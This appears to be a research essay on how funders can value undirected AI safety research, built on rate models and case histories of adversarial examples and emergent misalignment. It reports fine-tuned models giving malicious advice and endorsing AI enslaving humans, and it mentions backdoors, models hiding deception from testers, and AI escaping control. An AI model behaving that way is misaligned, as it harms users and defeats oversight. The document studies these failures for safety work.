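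A funder can use a time horizon to estimate when a failure mode will become dangerous by guessing what the failure mode requires. Suppose a certain kind of deception becomes dangerous once models can carry out projects eight times longer than they can now. That would take three doublings, or one year. If we treat that year as the average wait, c = 1.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which at four months per doubling moves the date in the example by about five months. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than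 one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so "three more doublings" may not always mean the same amount of progress.

The sharpest disagreement is about whether test results carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's curve with data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. At four months per doubling, these gaps amount to a delay of less than two years, which would lower c in the example from 1 to a little under 0.4. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, the delay will grow and c should fall further.

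METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Cotra's summary of the findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months, and AI's own contribution to research is probably the main reason the faster pace has lasted. METR would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

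### What value of c this suggests

Forecasts that combine such evidence convert directly. If somebody gives a chance q that an event will happen within T years, the constant rate that matches is

c = −ln(1 − q) / T

Within days of METR's assessment, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Since 2028 is a little under 14 months away, this implies a c of about 0.4 to 0.9. In an Institute for Security and Technology survey on AI and national security, the median respondent's best guess for artificial general intelligence was 2032, with 90% confidence that it would arrive by 2040. Counted from now, those answers imply a c between 0.1 and 0.2.

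Neither forecast is about a failure mode. Some failures can do serious harm well before AI reaches general intelligence, and for some of those the danger date has already passed. Others may need abilities that arrive later. For a danger that arises only once AI outperforms experts across the board, 0.1 to 0.9 is a reasonable range for c, and the newest evidence favours the upper half. The worked example's c = 0.25 is on the slow side for such a danger.

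With d and u held fixed and a one-year lag, the gain stays between 1.7 and 3.1 points over this range. Two people whose estimates of the speed of AI differ by a factor of nine would therefore differ by less than a factor of two on the value of undirected research. The gain varies this little only if the lag is short. If defences take two years instead of one, the gain at c = 0.9 drops to 0.7 points.

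A funder who thinks c is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 should calculate the gain for each value and average the two, which gives about 1.9 points with a one-year lag. Using the average rate of 0.5 instead gives 2.8 points, which is too high because undirected research helps more at 0.5 than at either 0.1 or 0.9.

Any value of c may also need revising soon. Three months before Lifland and colleagues made their November forecast, the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up they now infer from METR's findings.

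### Relaxing the assumptions

#### Constant rates

The capability rate may well rise. Cotra points out that if better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, the acceleration could compound. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats this as a separate question from whether AI will soon automate AI research. He became much more confident in early automation but only moderately more confident in runaway acceleration afterwards, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress.

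If c starts at 0.25 and doubles every year, the gain in the example is about 5.5 points, or 3.4 with a one-year lag. Both figures are higher than before because the danger now tends to come in the next few years, when threat-directed research is often unfinished.

The discovery rates can change too. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, a 2022 report, suggests that safety research might slow down as the easiest results run out, or speed up as more researchers join and the models they study come to resemble the dangerous ones, making their experiments more relevant. The report's guess is that these effects roughly cancel. If instead d doubles to 1 while u stays at 0.1, the gain without a lag falls from 3.9 points to 1.5. AI that does safety research could raise both rates.

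#### Independence

The formula treats three times as independent: when undirected research finds a failure mode, when threat-directed research finds it, and when it becomes dangerous. In practice the two searches overlap, because both groups of researchers study the same models and read each other's papers, and a failure mode that is hard for one group to find may also be hard for the other. If undirected research mostly finds what threat-directed research was about to find, the time gained is less than the formula gives.

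Some failure modes may not exist until models reach a certain level of ability, so testing earlier models cannot expose them. The time between when such a failure first appears and when it becomes dangerous may be short. Starting the search earlier does not help in that case, but a theory that predicts the failure in advance could, and this is one of the better arguments for undirected research.

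#### One sharp danger date

If everybody knew that the danger would arrive in exactly four years, the gain without a lag would be 4.5 points, close to the 3.9 in the example. The gain would be only 0.4 points if everybody knew it would arrive in exactly ten years, compared with 2.4 when ten years is the average. So when the danger is distant, most of the reason to hurry is uncertainty about when it will arrive.

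The harm from many failure modes does not occur on a single date. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* uses Bostrom's distinction between step risks, which come all at once with some event, and state risks, which build up for as long as the world stays vulnerable. The model fits a step risk, such as an AI system permanently escaping human control. A jailbreak that criminals use every week is closer to a state risk, so even a late discovery prevents all the harm that would have come afterwards.

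When harm builds up steadily, the relevant measure is exposure, the time between the danger date and a working defence. With c = 0.25 and a one-year lag, exposure averages 12.9 months without undirected research and 10.4 months with it. The value of the research is the 2.5 months saved multiplied by the harm per month, which is Bostrom's formula with the harmless months excluded.

#### Harm that reveals its own cause

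Serious harm may expose the failure mode at once, without any research, as when a model visibly wrecks a company's records. Suppose everybody learns of the failure by the danger date at the latest, and that a defence takes a year from when they learn of it. Exposure then averages 4.9 months without undirected research and 4.5 months with it, so the research shortens exposure by only about 13 days, compared with 2.5 months when the harm stays hidden.

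Small incidents before the danger date also raise d, because they give threat-directed researchers something to look for. This lowers what undirected research can add.

This favours spending money for undirected research on failures that people would not recognise when they happened, or that would do irreversible damage the first time, when learning from them would come too late. Deception may belong in both groups, because the people a model deceives may see the damage without ever connecting it to the model.

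## Estimating how much sooner a failure mode was found

Nobody can observe when someone else would have made a discovery, but there is often evidence of how close rival researchers were, such as e-mails, talks and papers that nearly reach the same result. A few well-documented cases can suggest whether the first discoverers in this field tend to be weeks, months or years ahead, and so whether the model's discovery rates d and u are plausible, though they cannot predict what the next grant will find.

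### A procedure for dating a discovery

1. Date the finding. Write it down in one sentence, narrow enough to tell whether another team had it too. Record when the team first saw the effect and when it told other people. The time gained usually runs from the later date, because developers cannot act on a result they have not heard about.
2. List the teams that were already close. Some will have been using the same method or the same models. Others may belong to a neighbouring field that has a different name for the problem.
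3. Find the nearest independent result, meaning the closest that anybody came without knowing about the finding. If a later team independently found the whole thing, its date sets an upper limit on the time gained.
4. Estimate the missing steps between that result and the finding. For each step, ask how long the work would take and how long it would be before somebody thought of doing it.
5. State a range, with a probability for each part of it.

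Hindsight makes the estimate too short, because every missing step looks easy once people know the answer. The best protection is evidence from before the finding was announced, such as a forecast or a rival's research plan.

Publication can make the estimate too long, because rivals may drop a problem once another team has published. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein measured part of this effect in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*. Structural biologists deposit new protein structures in a shared database that keeps them confidential until release, so Hill and Stein could identify teams that had solved the same structure before either result was public. The team that was beaten to publication was only about 2.5% less likely to publish, so rivals who have nearly finished tend to leave a record. The study could not count teams that gave up earlier. The lack of a second paper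 is therefore fair evidence that no rival was a month behind, but a rival a year behind could have given up without leaving a record.

A funder that studies only discoveries someone else also made independently will also underestimate how much sooner the research revealed them. If nobody else would have found something for 30 years, a second independent discovery is unlikely, because other people will read about the first one before then. The funder's sample will therefore contain disproportionately many discoveries that were made only slightly sooner.

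### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier fail. In the best-known kind, an altered picture of a panda looks unchanged to a person, but a network that classified the original correctly mislabels the altered copy.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term. They were studying what deep networks learn, with no attacker in mind. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that would make the network give x + r the label l. They did this approximately, by minimising

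c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

where the loss measures how far the network is from answering l, and c sets how heavily the search penalises large changes. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, report that the team expected to see visible changes to the objects or the background. Instead, the changes were almost imperceptible, and the team could produce them for every image it tried on every network it studied. On handwritten digits, tiny alterations brought a network's accuracy to zero, while random noise about 16 times as large still left half the digits correctly classified. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data.

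In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, the security researchers Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) set out to evade malware detectors. Two of them had recently built a detector for malicious PDF files and found it almost impossible to evade. Their most aggressive attack worked on 0.025% of files, and they credited the detector's nonlinear design for this robustness. Biggio suspected that they had used the wrong attack. The new attack used gradient descent to lower the detector's "malicious" score, while limiting how far the file could move from the original. Adding five to ten keywords to a file was nearly always enough to evade linear detectors. Nonlinear detectors took more changes to evade, but they also failed. An attacker who had only a copy of the detector, trained on 100 files, did almost as well.

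The team also tested small neural networks, which at first seemed "much more robust". The score was nearly flat in many places, so the attack had no slope to follow. It worked much better after the team added a term that pulled each malicious file towards typical harmless ones.

| Finding | First published by |
|---|---|
| Small edits to an e-mail fool linear spam filters | Security researchers, 2004 |
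| Gradient attacks fool nonlinear classifiers, including small neural networks | Biggio and colleagues, 2013 |
| An attack built on a copy of a classifier also fools the original | Biggio and colleagues, 2013 |
| Imperceptible changes fool deep image networks | Szegedy and colleagues, late 2013 |
| The same altered image fools networks with different designs | Szegedy and colleagues, late 2013 |

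*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) describes the two discoveries as concurrent. Goodfellow worked on the Szegedy paper, and his earliest written record of that research is an e-mail from 2012, before Biggio's team published. The date of discovery matters for credit, but the results could help other people only once they were published.

The time gained depends on which finding the funder dates. The undirected team gained no time on the finding that gradient attacks can fool a neural network, because the threat-directed team had already published it. To find that imperceptible changes fool deep image networks, someone still had to run Biggio's attack on a large image network and look at the result. That work might have taken weeks, since the attack already applied to any classifier with a usable gradient.

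It is harder to say when somebody would have thought of it. Biggio's team was interested in malware, had found neural networks comparatively hard to attack, and preferred changes that caused confident mistakes over the smallest possible changes. But Goodfellow notes that image classifiers only began to match people on standard tests in about 2013. Before then, mistakes were so common that few researchers were interested in one more kind. As classifiers improved, many more people were about to have a reason to look. A reasonable range for the time gained is six months to two years, though this is a judgement.

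People building deep networks may have learned of the weakness sooner by more than that margin. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) found that recent deep-network papers seemed unaware of the earlier security research. Biggio and Roli list several methods that deep-learning researchers reinvented, including attacks through a copied model. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) had to point out that linear classifiers share the weakness, ten years after the spam-filter work. A funder should therefore ask when the developers who need a finding would have learned of it, since that can be years after it was first published in another field.

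Even a two-year lead probably prevented little harm. Spammers were already evading filters, so the danger date for spam had passed. Goodfellow wrote in 2018 that imperceptible changes to images were not yet a practical security problem and that nobody had fixed the weakness, so the repair lag L is more than four years. In 2026, researchers were still working out how widespread the weakness is, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

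### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning gives a trained model further training on a small set of examples. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes the user had not asked for. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, giving malicious advice and asserting that AI should enslave humans. The team called this emergent misalignment. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, who worked on the study, explains that secure versions of the same code did not have this effect. The effect also mostly disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

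#### How the team noticed

Betley's account, *finding emergent misalignment*, begins with a different project, on whether models can describe behaviour they learned in training. The team submitted a paper on it at the start of October 2024 and could have published soon afterwards, but decided to run more experiments. One was a low-priority retry of the insecure-code test, which had failed earlier because OpenAI's automated checks rejected the training data. Betley got a revised version accepted, then asked the resulting model how well its values matched human ones. It gave itself a much lower rating than the original model had given itself. Anna Sztyber, a colleague, suggested checking whether the rating was accurate. The model refused a dangerous request, but when they asked for its thoughts on humans and AI, it eventually gave a clearly misaligned answer.

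Betley thinks the team was very lucky to find the effect. With 2,000 examples instead of 6,000, it is very weak. The question about humans and AI, in its final wording, gets a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time, and at that stage nobody was asking it a hundred times.

This is weaker evidence for undirected funding than it first appears, because by then the team's main purpose was to detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour. Anyone funding that work was funding threat-directed research. The case shows that researchers can find one failure mode while looking for another, and that free time to follow up an odd answer can matter more than whether the grant was labelled directed or undirected.

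#### What people knew and expected

Researchers already knew that fine-tuning could damage a model's safety training. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that this can happen even with ordinary, harmless data. But refusing fewer harmful requests is a different failure mode from responding maliciously to innocent ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the two as related but distinct.

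Before publishing, the team gave researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans, according to a summary by Evans quoted in the blogger thezvi's *On Emergent Misalignment*. After publication, some people said online that they had expected the results. One person had predicted something similar, but only that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably.

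The survey protects well against hindsight bias, but it shows only that few people would have reached the result by reasoning. The funder wants to know how much sooner the result was found, and that also depends on when another team might have found it by accident, as Betley's team did.

One team nearly found this failure mode. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 100 false answers to trivia questions, then tested them on provocative prompts. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's average score rose from 0.18 to 0.26 and that of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from 0.20 to 0.32. The team first posted its paper in the same month as Betley's, and these figures appear in a version dated June. The team suggested that models generalise from wrong facts to wrong norms and called for experiments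 to explain why. It did not test for other kinds of misbehaviour or make the comparisons that would isolate the cause.

#### How fast others built on it

By 23 April, Evans (2025) had reported in a talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, that the effect was stronger in the newer GPT-4.1 and also appeared in reasoning models. In June, OpenAI published its own study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance, and by rewarding a model for wrong answers. The researchers compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a pattern they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Further training on 200 harmless examples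 also removed the misbehaviour.

Researchers therefore had a remedy that worked in the laboratory about four months after publication. However, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), later researchers found that certain prompts can still trigger the misbehaviour even after some defences have reduced it.

The quick follow-up shows that the work was easy for people who knew what to look for, but not that anybody was about to look. A rival could easily have picked a set-up in which little happens. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best earlier open model gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time after training on insecure code. Models trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in all nine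 models tested. One reader objected that advice is much closer than code to the test questions, so the generalisation was less broad than it seemed. A later replication by Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, mostly the largest.

A more recent case suggests that such a failure can go unnoticed even after researchers have a name for it. AI companies train "helpful-only" models, which answer every request, to measure what a model could do without safeguards. In the 80,000 Hours interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in June and July 2026, Evans said people had recently found some of Anthropic's helpful-only models to be somewhat misaligned. Anthropic had not intended this or known about it while using them. Evans did not explain who noticed or how, so the procedure cannot date this discovery.

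#### An estimate

These probabilities for emergent misalignment are judgements that another reader of the same evidence could reasonably change:

- There is a 30% chance that the lead was about three months. Results like Vaugrante's would have prompted somebody to test for a wider range of bad behaviour.
- There is a 50% chance that it was about a year. A developer would have met the problem while training models on tasks where they can cheat. Anthropic later produced broad misalignment in this way, though it was following up Betley's result.
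- There is a 20% chance that it was about two and a half years, because nobody would have connected a few strange answers.

The average is 13 months, and the last possibility supplies nearly half of it.

### How often discoveries have twins

Two cases are too few to estimate a base rate. The classic attempt at one is *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), in which William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Ninety had two discoverers, 36 had three, and 22 had four or more. Ogburn and Thomas argued that inventions come when a culture has the necessary parts, regardless of who is alive.

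The sociologist Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), arguing that nearly every discovery would have been made again by someone else if the first had not been published. His evidence included scientists who had abandoned work already well under way because somebody else's paper had appeared. He and Elinor Barber had also studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. In a 1963 follow-up, he reported that the discoveries came within a year of each other in about a fifth of the 264 cases and were ten or more years apart in about a third.

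Neither list includes discoveries without a twin, so neither directly shows how common twins are. The historian Derek de Solla Price suggested a way round this. Suppose that independent discoveries of the same thing arrive at random, with an average of μ discoverers each. The number of discoverers then follows a Poisson distribution:

chance of exactly k discoverers = μᵏ × exp(−μ) / k!

In this distribution, the number of discoveries with three discoverers is μ/3 times the number with two. Ogburn and Thomas's counts of 36 and 90 give μ = 1.2, and Merton's counts of 51 and 179 give about 0.85. The number of discoveries with a single discoverer should be 2/μ times the number with two, or about 150 singletons compared with Ogburn and Thomas's 148 multiples, and about 420 compared with Merton's 264.

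By this estimate, between two-fifths and a half of discoveries were made independently more than once. The estimate is crude because both lists favour famous cases, and their compilers sometimes counted two discoveries as the same when they only overlapped, as Biggio's and Szegedy's did. Still, most discoveries could have had only one discoverer even though there are hundreds of examples of multiple discovery.

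### Software flaws

Computer security offers better data, because researchers record when they find a flaw. Governments also need to know how often others rediscover flaws, because an agency that keeps one secret for spying relies on nobody else finding it soon. Two studies published in 2017 tried to measure how often this rediscovery happens.

In *Taking Stock: Estimating Vulnerability Rediscovery*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 serious flaws in the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the Android operating system and the encryption software OpenSSL. They used reports that the software's maintainers had marked as duplicates to estimate that 15% to 20% of flaws are found independently by at least two people within a year. For Android, the figure reached 20% within 90 days.

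Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND obtained data on about 200 software flaws that a private group had found and exploited between 2002 and 2016. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, they checked which had since become public. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of a given stock of secret flaws within a year.

The rates differ mainly because the studies observed different flaws and counted different events. Herr and colleagues studied flaws in popular products, which many people search, often for a reward. Maintainers' records also contain many flaws that are easy to find, and a new testing tool can lead several people to the same one in the same week. Ablon and Bogart's flaws came from a private group that wanted flaws that would stay secret. Ablon and Bogart could also count a rediscovery only if somebody made it public. Their figure is therefore probably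 too low as a rate of rediscovery by anybody, but closer to what a funder wants to know, which is when the people who build defences would have heard about the flaw.

### From a yearly rate to a delay

If others rediscover a share q of findings within a year, the conversion used earlier for forecasts gives a constant rediscovery rate of h = −ln(1 − q) per year, and the average delay until rediscovery is 1/h years. This average includes delays of several decades, so a funder may prefer to count only the time gained within some period of T years, which averages (1 − exp(−hT))/h years.

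| Rediscovered within a year | Rate h | Average delay | Average time gained within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 0.059 | 17.0 years | 4.3 years |
| 15% | 0.163 | 6.2 years | 3.4 years |
| 20% | 0.223 | 4.5 years | 3.0 years |

The average delays differ almost fourfold, but the time gained within five years differs by less than half. If the danger date is near, much of the disagreement between the studies is about the period after it, when finding a failure mode sooner no longer helps.

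The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful. If people had kept rediscovering Android flaws at the rate of the first 90 days, the share rediscovered would have passed 25% by day 120. It was a little over 21%. People rediscover easy flaws sooner than hard ones, and nobody can rediscover a flaw once a developer has fixed it. Ablon and Bogart estimate that a secret flaw lasts 6.9 years on average, far less than the 17 years that their one-year figure implies at a constant rate. A delay calculated from a single yearly rate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

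Substituting h for d in the race against danger gives the chance that others would have made the finding in time. With the illustrative capability rate c = 0.25 and no repair lag, that chance, h/(h + c), is 19% at the lowest h in the table and 47% at the highest. In the remaining 81% or 53% of cases, the original finding would be a unique discovery.

### How far the figures carry over to AI

An AI failure mode is closer to a whole type of software flaw than to one mistake in one program, so people have many more chances to notice it. AI researchers also concentrate on a few well-known models, much as bug hunters concentrate on popular browsers. Both facts suggest that AI failure modes are rediscovered faster than the flaws in the software studies. The increasing use of AI to search for them also suggests this, since the 2017 figures describe an earlier period.

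Bug hunters, however, know what they are looking for and can usually tell when they have found it, but before 2025 hardly anybody had a reason to ask a model trained on insecure code what it thought of humanity. When a failure mode appears only in stronger models, several teams may find it at almost the same time once those models exist, whatever the average rate.

The illustrative d = 0.5 is more than twice the highest software rate, 0.223. If d were 0.2, near that rate, the gain from undirected research in the earlier example would rise from 3.9 percentage points to 10.1. By contrast, the emergent-misalignment estimate of a lead of about 13 months implies a rediscovery rate a little below 1, close to the earlier d = 1 case, where the gain was only 1.5 points.

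The higher rate is more plausible for misbehaviour that anybody can see by talking to a popular model. The software rates are a better starting point for failures that appear only under unusual conditions or that a deceptive model hides from its testers. Even the 5.7% figure may be too high for these failures, because the flaws in that study were not being actively concealed.

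## Counting the help that basic findings give to threat-directed research

Undirected research can help other researchers discover a failure mode sooner, even if it doesn't find the failure mode itself. For example, an explanation of how networks store concepts could help them choose better places to look for deception. If such findings make threat-directed research 10% faster, the search aid m is 0.1, and the discovery rate rises from d to d(1 + m).

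With the illustrative d = 0.5, the new rate is 0.55 per year. In the race between discovery and danger, this gives

gain = mdc / ((d + c)(d(1 + m) + c))

At c = 0.25 with no repair lag, the chance of finding the failure mode in time rises from 66.7% to 68.8%, even if undirected researchers never find anything dangerous themselves. A one-year repair lag reduces this 2.1-point gain to 1.6 points. The value m = 0.1, like the other rates, is an illustrative guess.

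The formula is the same as for direct discoveries, with md in place of u, so a search aid of 0.1 adds as much here as a direct discovery rate of 0.05. If undirected research has both effects, with u = 0.1 and m = 0.1, the total gain is 5.6 points. This is slightly less than the sum of the separate gains, 3.9 and 2.1 points, because sometimes either effect alone would have been enough.

### Slow searches and fast ones

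A search aid multiplies the speed of a search under way, so its value depends on how fast that search already is. The table compares a search aid with direct discoveries, holding c at 0.25.

| d | Found in time without undirected research | Gain from m = 0.1 | Gain from u = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 points | 28.6 points |
| 0.1 | 28.6% | 2.0 points | 15.9 points |
| 0.25 | 50.0% | 2.4 points | 8.3 points |
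| 0.5 | 66.7% | 2.1 points | 3.9 points |
| 1 | 80.0% | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 2 | 88.9% | 0.9 points | 0.5 points |

The search aid adds nothing when nobody is looking for a failure mode. Hardly anyone was looking for emergent misalignment before Betley's team found it, so a better theory of fine-tuning would have had no search to speed up and could only have prompted someone to start one. Search aid matters most for failure modes that already have a name and a few teams working on them. A 10% aid adds at most 2.4 points for any one failure mode.

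But a single finding may help with many failure modes. If it helps with 30 that all have the base rates, a search aid of 0.1 leads researchers to find, on average, about 0.6 more of them in time. If it helps with only three, they find about 0.06 more.

The gain also depends heavily on when the help starts. If the help starts immediately but lasts only three years, because another group would have supplied the same finding by then, the gain is still 1.9 points. If the help lasts forever but takes two years to reach threat-directed teams, the gain drops to 0.5 points, because there is only a 22% chance that neither the discovery nor the danger has come by then.

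### How basic knowledge guides a search

Economists have long thought that science makes practical invention cheaper. Nelson's (1959) survey, *The Economics of Invention*, listed the state of scientific knowledge among the main influences on the cost of invention. If a search costs less, the same budget pays for more searching, which is the effect that m represents. The size of this effect has been hard to determine. In *The Role of Knowledge in R&D Efficiency*, Nelson wrote that economists had struggled with the proposition that invention goes faster where technological knowledge is strong.

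*Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006) describes how basic science helps inventors. An inventor who understands the science can better judge which approaches are promising and which are likely to be dead ends. Science also supplies ways to test a design without building it at full size. Both kinds of help could apply to research on AI failure modes. For example, a theory that predicts which effects in small models will carry over to large ones would let a team with little computing power run useful tests and skip the useless ones.

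Nelson also thought that people exaggerate how much basic science helps applied work. Engineers use many solutions that work for reasons nobody fully understands, and even in fields with strong science, experts disagree about how to proceed and work by trial and error. Sometimes practical work comes first and prompts new theory. A team at Bell Laboratories under William Shockley built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted, and this led Shockley to new theoretical work on semiconductors. Similarly, a team looking for backdoors in AI models found emergent misalignment, which gave other researchers a puzzle about how models generalise.

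Nelson cited two surveys that asked managers of industrial research which academic fields had contributed most to their successes. The managers mostly named fields where researchers seek deep understanding with practical problems in mind, such as engineering, materials science and computer science. Such work is closer to what the OECD calls oriented basic research than to research with no intended use. The surveys give a safety funder reason to expect more help in the search for failure modes from a study of how fine-tuning changes a model than from a study of chords in Bach.

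Fleming and Sorenson (2004), in *Science as a map in technological search*, used patents to test when science helps invention most. They treated invention as a search for useful combinations of components. Suppose a device has ten components, each with two versions. If the components work independently, an inventor can find the best design with ten comparisons, one per component. If every component affects how well the others work, the inventor may have to try all 1,024 combinations. An inventor who understands why the components interact can rule out most of these in advance.

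Fleming and Sorenson estimated how strongly a patent's components interact from how readily earlier inventors had combined them with others. Components that had appeared in many different combinations counted as easy to combine. They took a patent's references to scientific publications as a sign that the inventor had drawn on science, and used citations from later patents to measure the invention's usefulness. Science helped most when the components interacted strongly. Fleming and Sorenson argue that science leads inventors more directly to useful combinations, steers them away from fruitless ones, and gives them a reason to keep going when early attempts fail.

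The result is a correlation, so part of it could come from other differences between inventors who read scientific papers and those who don't. It also concerns how useful an invention was rather than how soon it came. Still, the distinction between loose and tight coupling is useful for AI. A jailbreak that depends on one phrase is easy to find by trying phrases one at a time. Emergent misalignment needed enough examples, a suitable model and the right question together, and Betley's team could easily have missed it by changing any of them. If the patent result also holds for AI, theory should speed up the search for failures like this much more than the search for simple jailbreaks.

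### Tracing weapons and inventions to their sources

In the 1960s, two parts of the American government studied how much basic research had contributed to practical technology, and they reached opposite conclusions.

*Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) reports a Defense Department study of 20 weapon systems and other pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris missile, a torpedo and a transport aircraft. Teams of scientists and engineers compared each system with the one it replaced, listed the new technology, and traced it back to 710 events in which somebody had a new idea and tested it. About 61% of these events had a specific military system as their objective, and more than 85% of the technological events came after a group working on applications had defined the problem. Only a handful came from undirected research.

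The National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research, commissioned a reply. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES, covers five civilian innovations: magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, a method for studying unstable molecules. Its teams classified about 70% of the events they traced as research with no practical mission. They traced ferrites back to crystal chemistry in 1895.

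Part of the disagreement comes from how far back each study looked. Hindsight's teams counted only work done since the Second World War, usually within 20 years of the system they were studying, while the TRACES teams went back as far as the 1850s. In the TRACES histories, 70% of the research without a mission was complete 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-led research. A 20-year limit would therefore have excluded most of the research without a mission but kept most of the mission-led research.

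The time limit probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two studies' results. In Hindsight's data, the number of events declines towards the early end of the 20-year period, which suggests that a longer period would not have added many improvements like the recent ones. Hindsight also examined successors to existing weapons, whereas TRACES examined new inventions, and new kinds of technology may owe more to basic science. Each TRACES team classified its own events without detailed common rules. Each study's findings also favoured the kind of research its sponsor funded.

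Another weakness of counting events is that a minor improvement gets the same weight as the transistor. Project Hindsight's report warns against concluding that basic science has little value, and says that people who knew nothing of the theory of electrons in solids probably could not have invented the transistor.

Both studies can show which earlier findings a weapon or an invention used, but not when somebody would have developed it without one of those findings. Ferrites might have come a few months later without the crystal chemistry of 1895, or decades later, and a long list of earlier findings that led to them is compatible with either.

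They do provide evidence about delay, and it is discouraging for a safety funder. In Hindsight, directed basic research took about nine years to reach the development of a weapon system, and some undirected research took 20 years or more. At the illustrative rates, the chance that neither discovery nor danger has come after nine years is about 1 in 850, so help that took that long would add almost nothing to the chance of finding a failure mode in time.

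Neural-network research can move faster than that, as the quick follow-up to emergent misalignment showed, but a new theory may take much longer to become a method a safety team can use. The help today's teams get from older theory is already included in d, so it can't be credited to the next grant.

Project Hindsight found one benefit of undirected research that its count of events largely missed. Engineers learned older science as students and later looked up established results in handbooks. Among the people responsible for the events, 10.5% had doctorates, compared with 1.2% in a survey that mainly covered the defence and aerospace industry. The report considers whether the qualities that lead people to take doctorates also make them inventive, in which case the education itself may explain only part of the difference. In AI, a student who learns the mathematics of training on an undirected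 grant may later join a team that studies deception. This would add to m, but only after the student had finished studying.

### What happens when a field gets more money

Medical research has produced larger studies. In *The applied value of public investments in biomedical research*, Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat (2017) linked 27 years of grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to later patents. About 10% of the grants led directly to a patent, but about 30% produced articles that patents cited. Basic and applied grants did not differ systematically in how likely patents were to cite their results.

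This suggests that looking only at direct products misses most of the connections between research and use. But these connections still show only ancestry, on a larger scale. A patent may cite an article because the inventor needed it or because it gives useful background. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) notes that some scholars read these citations as a sign that the science and the technology are related, which is a much weaker claim than saying the science sped up the technology.

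Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat (2019) came closer to measuring cause and effect in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*. Areas of medicine that get more money may be the ones where progress was about to happen anyway, so simply comparing well-funded and poorly funded areas could mislead. The team instead used a quirk in how the NIH awards grants. Its institutes mostly specialise in diseases, but they rely on rankings from review panels that mostly specialise in scientific topics. An application's rank depends partly on the competition it happened to face in its panel, so some research areas got more money than others with equally promising applications.

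An extra $10 million in NIH funding led to between two and three more patents by private companies. About half of these patents were for diseases other than the one funded. A funder who counted only patents for the intended disease would have missed about half of the benefit. A safety funder who counts only one failure mode might undercount in the same way.

This is the only study described so far that was designed to estimate what would have happened without the research, but it measures extra patents, not time gained. Some of the patents may have been for inventions that companies would otherwise have made two years later, and others for inventions they would never have made. Nobody can therefore convert the result into a value of m for medicine, let alone for AI.

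### A safety audit that looked inside the model

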